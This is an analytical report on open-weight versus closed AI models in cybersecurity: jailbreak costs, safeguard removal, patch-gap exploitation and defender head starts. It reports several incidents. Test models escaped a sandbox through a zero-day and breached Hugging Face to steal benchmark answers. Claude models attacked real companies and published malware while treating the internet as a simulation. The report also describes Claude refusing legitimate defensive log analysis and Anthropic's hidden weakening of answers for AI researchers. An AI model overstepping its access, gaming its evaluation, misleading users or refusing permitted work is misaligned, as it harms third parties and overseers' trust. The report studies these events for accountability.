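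Anthropic also set 100 tasks in which a model had to take control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. In another trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour overseeing it. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This result is more worrying than the ExploitBench score, because nobody had told the model where the flaws were.

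In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious people but can also help defenders. Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards altogether at about $1,200.

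Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a finding that an open-weight rival is dangerous supports its case for keeping models closed. Anthropic also chose the attacks. Its staff have had the chance to protect Claude against techniques they know about, so Claude's perfect record in this test is weak evidence that it would resist techniques they don't know. Still, the gap between no successes and at least 64% is too wide for the choice of attacks to explain easily.

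Other testers support parts of the study. CAISI, the American government's testing body, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model in its own assessment, published on 17 September and quoted by Fasano and colleagues. CAISI doesn't sell models, although its government is competing with China over AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

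The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a set of 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each requiring several dependent steps, and recorded whether it refused. The model refused none of them, and it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Irregular also found that memorisation made some of GLM-5.3's scores less trustworthy. When its researchers hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, code memorised from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what someone has changed, but this won't help it with a company's private software. Closed models also used memorised code. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even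 though Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

### CAISI's mixed findings on GLM-5.2

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 shows why a single figure for "safeguards" can mislead. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and left the model's trained refusals intact.

CAISI first tried 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose, it never refused. Its training seems to have covered mainly requests that state a malicious purpose.

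The safety organisation SaferAI had a similar result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which could serve medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test. This suggests that its safeguards are strong, but also that it would frustrate a legitimate security team.

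GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that a model working for another person will follow them. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American models.

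Defences that stop strangers from taking control of a model are more likely than refusals to last after the weights are public. A company that runs GLM-5.2 to sort its email doesn't want a stranger to control it, so it has good reason to keep the defence. Refusals protect other people from the user, so a malicious user will want to remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results on refusals as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

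### Weak safeguards on closed models

FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for each of four closed models. Its toolkit combined parts of known jailbreaks and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

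| Closed model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every field tested; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

Some of the tricks that worked on Grok 4.5 came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI thought anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. Jailbreaking this closed model cost $58, compared with the $1,200 Vonk gives for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a jailbreak stops working if the developer blocks it, while an altered copy of GLM-5.3 stays altered. But a closed model this easy to jailbreak offers little protection until the developer acts.

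The figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so it doesn't certify Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as secure.

Jailbreaking a model can make its answers worse, but FAR.AI's Adam Gleave concluded that nobody should rely on this effect for safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* recounts that researchers at ETH Zurich trained a model to refuse mathematics questions and then jailbroke it, and its accuracy fell by up to 92%. More recent Anthropic research found that this loss had almost vanished in newer models.

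Attackers have also misused Claude outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI to build phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

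Other attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider and broke into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They also stole victims' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, a kind of misuse that checking who opened the account doesn't prevent.

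Anthropic found that the attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, it found no misuse of Fable or its Mythos-class models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. This fits FAR.AI's result for Fable 5. But Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected, and Fable 5 had been on sale only since June.

The disclosures support both sides of the dispute. Claude's safeguards didn't prevent serious crimes, but Anthropic could see the activity, stop it and warn the authorities. Z.ai couldn't do this for a privately run copy of GLM-5.3. Anthropic also benefits from publicising cases in which its monitoring worked.

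FAR.AI points out that attackers will probably try other models if one refuses them, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest capable model available. Fable 5's strong safeguards protect the public less if an attacker can spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead. If every closed developer matched Fable 5's safeguards, more attackers would turn to open models, and publishing weights would add more harm than it does now.

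### What a patch can and cannot repair

All the weaknesses FAR.AI found in closed models are of known types, and other companies already use defences against them. The developers of Grok and Gemini could therefore add the same defences.

But a developer that can patch a flaw doesn't always do so. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek also offers through an API. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, in areas that included weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged for anyone with access to the API, where DeepSeek could at least have blocked it.

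A patch also can't reverse what attackers have already done, so it prevents more harm the earlier a developer notices the misuse. Anthropic could cut the Russian group off from Claude, but it couldn't recover the identity records, and malware that the group had built with Claude's help can run without Claude.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filters and bans stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, so some researchers are trying to make the weights themselves safer. One approach is to remove dangerous documents from the training data so the model never learns from them. An attacker can easily reverse a model's refusals by fine-tuning, but restoring missing knowledge requires finding suitable material and training the model on it.

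The best results come from biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites experiments in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. In one of them, by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats.

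That filter also removed many harmless documents. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts the relevant document into the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in their own models. Filtering may therefore do little to stop a determined attacker who already has the right papers.

Results also vary with how developers carry out the filtering. One version that OpenAI's researchers tested on gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean retraining the model from the beginning. Filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness.

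Hacking may be the hardest case because attacking a program and repairing it require much of the same knowledge, so removing one ability could remove much of the other. Better filtering might therefore make a future open model safer in biology but do little about the hacking skills that worried Anthropic in GLM-5.3.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also train a model so that later attempts to fine-tune it for harm fail or take much longer. During training, they repeatedly simulate such an attack on a copy of the model, measure how much dangerous ability comes back, and adjust the original weights to make the next attack less effective. They also train the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful.

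Tamirisa and colleagues published an influential version of this method in 2024 and reported that its protections could survive hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack could defeat it. A developer can train a model against only some of the possible attacks, and an attacker with the weights can keep trying others in private. O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering withstood attacks more than ten times as long as existing methods applied after the main training.

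*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is to make this slow and expensive enough that most attackers give up. If tamper resistance raised the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards from $1,200 to $12,000, it might deter a lone fraudster, but it wouldn't stop the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss. And once one attacker had paid the $12,000 and posted the altered copy online, anyone else could use it.

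### Storing dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A model can also learn dangerous material in a separate part of its network, called a module. When the training software reaches a text about dangerous viruses, for example, it updates only the weights in that module. Afterwards the developer deletes the module and publishes the rest. In principle, the developer could also keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted scientists. With data filtering, it would have to train a second model to do this.

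In December 2025 Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic researchers, tested this idea by removing biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia. An attacker needed seven times as many training steps to restore that knowledge as they did when it had been removed by a standard method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The technique they tested also worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled, because related knowledge tended to collect in the module anyway.

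Their model had about 250 million parameters, roughly 3,000 times fewer than GLM-5.2, so it is weak evidence about whether the division would stay clean in a model that large. Hacking poses the same difficulty here as it does for filtering. If a model stores its understanding of software flaws in the removable module, the public version will be worse at fixing them, but if that understanding stays in the main network, deleting the module won't remove it.

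## Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more

Safeguards fail often enough that defenders have to expect attackers to use capable AI models. Closed developers such as Anthropic want to give selected defenders the best models first, so those defenders can fix their software before attackers get comparable models. Supporters of open weights want every defender to have the same tools as attackers from the start. The value of a head start depends on how much defenders can fix before it ends.

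### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic made its model Claude Mythos Preview available to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in software that many other people depend on. Fasano and colleagues write that the organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

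The figure comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. But Mozilla has paid security engineers, and that many reports could easily overwhelm a volunteer project with two maintainers.

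A few partners can protect many people this way, because one repair to Firefox reaches all its users. But they can't do much about weaknesses that exist in only one place, such as a hospital's reused password or badly configured server, which somebody at the hospital has to find.

### AISI's measurement of the lead

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British testing body AISI, compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones. For each open model, the researchers looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

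They first tested the models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, while the eight hardest usually require more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

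The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

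AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although the extra attempts help little if they all stall at the same step.

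The simulated network had no human defenders or security software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has fewer such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. The study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against generalizing from it to other abilities.

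In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, an open model, had only caught up with models from before those jumps, so nobody knew whether open models would match them as quickly.

### The tests of Kimi K3 and its successor

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the next candidate, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2 and with the best closed models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off.

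| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code on the target, out of 41 | Not compared here | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from making any of these attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if somebody gave it a way in.

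*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the zero in the table as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat", but that was one model's result, and another open model soon surpassed it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a month after Moonshot published Kimi K3. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. By that measure, Glasswing's lead lasted four to five months.

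Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Kimi did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 from June. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, and that on a harder version Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. With so few attempts, these results can't show which model is better, but they make a large difference unlikely. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

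Neither model could break into AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models already had. AISI therefore thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same while the hacking ability available to everyone has risen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers put the gap anywhere from three to ten months, partly because they measure different skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on a hacking index kept by the research group Epoch AI. An earlier study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder reported, used 291 hacking tasks and found a gap of about 5.7 months.

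Estimates of the gap in general ability are mostly lower. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, calculated about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the shortest estimate, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. It puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, so the estimate can nearly double depending only on which open model is measured.

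The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that open models may be further behind in hacking because their developers use distillation, which means training on closed models' answers. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so those answers would include fewer good examples of hacking than of ordinary programming. If so, better refusals on closed models would also help to preserve their lead in hacking. Z.ai's later progress came from having GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks, which doesn't require answers from another developer's model.

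The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

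Researchers also use different start and end dates to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Mythos 5 by four months if they count to its release and five if they count to the publication of its weights, when users could first remove its safeguards. These comparisons exclude closed models that companies never release. The gap also shrinks when a strong open model appears, then grows until the next one.

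The hacking estimates are more useful than the general ones to a company that wants to know how long it has to fix its software. They mostly fall between four and seven months.

### How much defenders could fix

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. After *t* days, the share still unfixed is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/60, which is 25% after four months (120 days), 9% after seven months and 3% after ten months. Of 10,000 flaws, about 2,500, 900 and 300 would remain.

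The 60 days are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Still open after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 60 days | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 180 days | 63% | 45% | 31% |

In the 60-day case, shrinking the lead from ten months to four leaves eight times as many flaws open. Cutting the repair time from 60 days to 30 would recover most of that loss, because the share of flaws still open after four months would fall from 25% to 6%. Doubling the four-month lead to eight months would help defenders as much.

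Real figures on repair times are patchy. Mozilla's 423 fixes in a month suggest that a well-staffed project can move faster than the 60-day case. Firefox and Google's Chrome now get weekly updates. But browsers update themselves, and neither figure shows how long a factory or a hospital takes to install a repair. The blogger jyn, who agrees with Anthropic that time is running out, calls deploying the fixes "the hard remaining part".

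Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to work with the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It built a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack would have copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page with that version.

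Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including a realistic test environment that an attacker might also need. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome and failed to break in. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

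Closed models can also turn patches into attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches, and used eight of 21 Windows kernel patches to take full control of the system, without access to the source code.

The sum above treats every fixed flaw as safe, but users remain exposed until they get the update. A burst of fixes like Mozilla's in April gives attackers hundreds of clues to those flaws at once. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

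Abandoned software and old equipment will probably account for a disproportionate share of the flaws that remain, and attackers need only one flaw to get in.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-known example of a defender who needed an open model began with a test at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual filters to measure their full ability.

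The test environment had no direct internet connection. The models could install software packages only through an intermediary program, Artifactory. They found a flaw in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about (a zero-day) and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

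On Hugging Face's side, the attack started with a malicious dataset uploaded to the site. When the site processed it, the dataset exploited two weaknesses to run its own code on a company machine. From there the models collected passwords and access keys, spread to several groups of servers over a weekend, and eventually took test solutions from a production database. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacking models also reached a limited set of internal datasets, but that there was no evidence of tampering with the public models.

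AI software that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts flagged the break-in. But it didn't raise the alerts' priority as it should have, so nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was happening, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The staff then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report that Brookings quotes. To analyse an attack, the staff had to show the model the attacker's real commands and code, and the safeguards did not distinguish between studying an exploit and launching one.

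So the staff ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The model helped them rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. No attack data or credentials left the company during the analysis.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it that day, but neither company knew whose model was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack on Artifactory, and a day later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials from its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI only then realised that the two incidents were the same (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

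Both sides of the debate cited the story. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said the guardrails had harmed defensive security and that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models accept. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business is built on open models. In its own disclosure, the company was more careful, saying that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

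The attacking models in the intrusion were closed, so it isn't evidence that open weights help attackers. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the logs despite being several months behind the best closed models, so the intrusion also doesn't show that defenders need the newest model immediately.

### Whether trusted access would have been enough

After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security teams. If Hugging Face had been enrolled earlier, its staff could probably have done most of the analysis with an OpenAI model.

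But vetting has to happen before an emergency. If a company as prominent as Hugging Face wasn't enrolled when it needed help, a regional hospital probably wouldn't be either. A team also needs approval from the provider whose model it is using, since approval from OpenAI doesn't stop Claude from refusing. Developers could solve part of this by recognising one another's vetted teams, or by approving emergency requests within an hour or so.

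Even with trusted access, Hugging Face would have had to send logs containing working credentials to an outside company during an investigation. That company might have been OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack. Sending OpenAI the logs would have given evidence to the company responsible, though it might also have helped OpenAI recognise its own test sooner.

Defenders who can run a model locally avoid refusals and keep their data private. Hugging Face could run a model with 753 billion parameters on its own hardware. A small company would probably have to rent a host and send its data there, so for many defenders the advantage of an open-weight model over trusted access is freedom from refusals more than privacy.

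### Arming every defender

Saxe's case for wide access in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* doesn't depend on open weights being safe. Before GLM-5.2, he argues, attackers who wanted a capable model had to use a company that logged their requests, so investigators could later discover their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 let them work in private on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Meanwhile, the US government's June order had taken Mythos, which runs on monitored servers, away from defenders.

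Saxe proposes giving defenders and the companies that build security products broad access to the best closed models, even if some attackers gain access too. He notes that defenders have been fixing the flaws these models find far faster than attackers have exploited new ones. His proposal would reach more people than Glasswing while keeping the weights private and preserving the ability to monitor and ban users.

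Tom Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (26 June 2026) draws a different conclusion from the same release. It agrees with the Five Eyes security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that organisations should prepare, because governments could no longer keep strong hacking abilities from attackers. This was premature, since in July the best closed models could still take over a target in about half of the ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. By December the claim was true of models as capable as those of June, but not of the newest models.

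Attackers and defenders both adopted GLM-5.2 quickly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier security work. Hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easy the model was to jailbreak. These reports don't show who gained more. Successful attacks eventually become public, while prevented ones usually don't, so the visible evidence will tend to make open models look worse than they are.

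Attackers can adopt models faster than defenders. A criminal can download a model and use it immediately, while a hospital has to buy hardware or a service, train its staff and avoid breaking the systems its patients depend on. Wide access gives both the same model, but the hospital may take months to benefit. It would gain more if its software suppliers had used those months to fix their products.

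For this reason, a head start followed by open release looks better than either strategy alone, if the lead is long enough to matter. Z.ai gave defenders a short head start by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, they would fix about 15% in two weeks. Glasswing's lead of four to five months would let them fix 75% to 82%.

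### Why biology may need the opposite answer

A lead of a few months is valuable in computer security because repairs take days or weeks. Biological defence takes far longer because people have to develop, test and manufacture vaccines and drugs. If closing half of the remaining gaps in biological defence took two years, 82% would still be open after a seven-month lead. The two years are an assumption, like the 60 days, but the true figure would have to be much shorter for a brief delay to achieve a lot.

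Cybersecurity and biology also differ in who needs the model. Almost every organisation with a computer network has to defend it, and no developer could vet them all. Far fewer people design vaccines or monitor outbreaks, and most of them work for laboratories, drug companies and health agencies that a developer can identify. Trusted access could therefore reach a large share of biological defenders while excluding most of the people who might misuse the model.

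This supports fairly wide access to hacking skills after defenders have had a head start, and lasting restrictions on the most dangerous biological skills. An old industrial controller that nobody can update is closer to the biological case, though, because finding its flaws helps attackers immediately and its owner may need years to replace it.

Publishing a model's weights also releases all of the model's skills together. To withhold the biological knowledge, a developer would first have to remove it, for example by filtering the training data, and make sure that users couldn't easily put it back.

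## Who holds control when models stay closed

Trusted access and lasting restrictions both depend on a developer who keeps the weights private staying in control of the model. Control covers four things: what users may do with the model, what the model itself does, who can copy the weights, and whether a government can overrule the developer. In 2026, developers of closed models firmly controlled what users could do with them. But several of these models attacked outside companies during tests, and the US government got one developer to switch off its best models in an evening.

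### Control over users

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it published a 319-page system card describing the model's abilities and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to people working on advanced AI, for example on the systems used to train large models, without telling them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, contrasts this with the model's restrictions on hacking and biology, where users see a notice that a less powerful model is answering.

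Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit affected about 0.03% of traffic, but it fell on researchers who compete with Anthropic or study models like its own, and they couldn't tell a weakened answer from a full-strength one. Howard, who had warned in 2023 that developers would keep the full model for themselves, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible, but not to remove it.

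The complaints worked because Anthropic had disclosed what it was doing. A developer could also train a hidden weakness into an open-weight model before releasing it. But users could try to remove it by fine-tuning, and the developer couldn't add another to copies already downloaded.

### Closed models in other companies' systems

Security testers often give a model a capture-the-flag exercise, where it must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Developers run these tests with their usual filters off. After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, the security company that also tested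 GLM-5.3. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Claude model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on |
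| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used one victim's credentials to get further in | It kept treating the internet as a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case in less depth |

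Mythos 5 went further than the other models. It needed an email address to publish its package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and it needed a phone number to get the email address. It looked for money to pay for a number but failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on a scanner belonging to a security company, which installs new packages to check them for malware. When Anthropic published its July report, the company had contacted two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

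Meta and Google had similar incidents with the same tester, Irregular. Meta's Muse Spark exploited a security flaw at another company, and a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the models found login details for two of the companies in public software repositories and guessed passwords until they got into the third.

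Google learned at the end of July that Gemini had breached other companies' systems but judged that it didn't need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the breaches in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said "the model acted appropriately". Her reason was that Gemini had apparently recognised that it was in the wrong systems and taken nothing, which is a lenient standard given that it had already guessed a stranger's password.

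Irregular says the breaches at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were all part of one issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, therefore reads them more as a failure to manage a supplier than as four developers losing control of four models. This reading explains how the models reached the internet. It also means four leading developers depended on the same testing company. Anthropic's fourth incident dates from January, so nobody noticed the open connections for about six months.

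But a supplier's mistake doesn't explain what the models did once they were online. In a separate incident that AISI reported on 4 August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Anthropic's changing explanation

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). In September it withdrew that reading, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found two faults in the models. They explained away evidence that the systems they had reached were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they recklessly kept working on the exercise even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still thinks none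 of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off.

To check, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

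Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. It searched about 481 million further transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic has an interest in a mild verdict, so its second, harsher verdict is more believable than its first. But the company also cites the incidents as a reason to slow frontier development across the industry, which would slow its competitors too. It has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently with access to its transcripts and staff.

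### What open release would have changed

Publishing the weights wouldn't have prevented these incidents. They happened during testing, and Z.ai or Moonshot could make the same configuration error with a model it meant to publish.

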